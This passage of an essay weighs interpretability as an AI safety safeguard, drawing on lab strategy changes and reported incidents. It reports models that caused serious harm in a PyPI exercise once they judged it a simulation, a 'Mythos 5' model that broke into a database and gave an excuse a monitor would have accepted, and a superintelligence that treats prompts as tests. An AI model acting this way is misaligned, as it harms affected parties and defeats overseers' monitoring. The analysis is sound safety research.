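In the PyPI exercise, the newer models did serious harm only after writing that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. We therefore can't tell what they would do in a situation they believed was real. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, so a model that learns to accept failure in coding tasks may not accept it in other tasks.

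Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that Anthropic knew what good behaviour looked like in these exercises, because a model should give up when a task can't be done honestly. If an audit found that a superintelligence had an unfamiliar aim, developers might not know what to teach it instead. If developers also keep choosing exercises by the score for biased reasoning, they will gradually train their models to do well on that score, even though it is never part of the reward.

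### Convincing other people

A finding can also be useful even if it doesn't lead to a repair. Evidence from inside a model might help persuade people to support the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

For that purpose, people outside the company must be able to check the evidence. Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 attack and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots" and says they support its case for a coordinated, verifiable way of pacing AI development.

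The case was persuasive mostly because the model had broken into somebody's database. NLA output describing a model as rationalising would convince far fewer people, and perhaps it shouldn't convince anyone, given how often such output is made up. But if governments wait for evidence as plain as a break-in, they will act only after a model has done harm, and with a superintelligence that may be too late. Interpretability would be most valuable here if it could produce convincing evidence earlier.

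### One safeguard among several

Neel Nanda takes a position between the optimists and Yudkowsky. He doesn't expect interpretability to detect deception reliably, but thinks it is worth having alongside other safeguards. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a discussion of his 2025 conversation with Wiblin, quotes him as saying there is no realistic way for researchers to understand enough of the mess inside a network to give the robust guarantees some people want.

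An imperfect safeguard can still substantially reduce the remaining danger. If three checks each miss 30% of dangerous models, and their failures are independent, 2.7% get past all three, compared with 9% with just two checks.

In practice, the failures may not be independent. In the Mythos 5 incident, the sandbox was open, the audits before release had not revealed anything so serious, and the Opus 4.8 monitor would have accepted the model's excuse. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked the attack, but the company had left them off because the exercise was about hacking. Better interpretability might have helped, because it wouldn't have depended on the sandbox or the model's written reasoning.

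A superintelligence would be a harder case because it might look for a plan that gets past every safeguard at once. Nanda's argument for relying on a collection of imperfect safeguards is strongest for models that fail in ordinary, uncoordinated ways, like the ones companies have now, and much weaker for an opponent that has studied all the safeguards' flaws.

### Two laboratories change course

The two best-known interpretability teams have both moved towards Nanda's view. His own team at Google DeepMind announced its change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith (2025) wrote with Nanda and six others, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. The team now tries to choose problems where its skills give it an advantage, and it measures progress by experiment.

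A typical project starts with a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the one researchers care about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought, or using a probe, and designing something more complicated only after these have failed. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they should set a time limit and then test their findings on a proxy task.

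Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand fully how networks work, by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. By December 2026 it was giving much more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting bad behaviour that a model doesn't write about and finding its cause.

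The reasons are partly encouraging for interpretability, because they include growing demand for it. Investigations like the one into the break-ins often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. The team also expects to need other ways of monitoring models as written reasoning becomes less informative.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the new approach. It argues that when researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods, the work that scores well survives rather than the work that helps people understand the model. It considers NLAs a failure on both counts.

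The best tools in AuditBench only prompted the subject, so a team that followed the scores might well drop interpretability and work on better prompts. That would be sensible for Llama 3.3 but could be a serious mistake for a superintelligence, which might recognise every prompt as a test and answer accordingly. The DeepMind team has a good reply, though. Years of aiming at full understanding without tests like AuditBench produced maps that turned out to be much less accurate than people had thought.

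The proposal to halt a superintelligence and study it at length depends on the kind of ambitious research that both teams have scaled back. Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible. Anthropic's team wants results within 6 to 18 months partly because it already has misbehaving models to investigate and more capable ones on the way. In a ten-year halt, researchers would have time to return to the goal of full understanding, but they would still need a way to tell whether they were getting closer to it.
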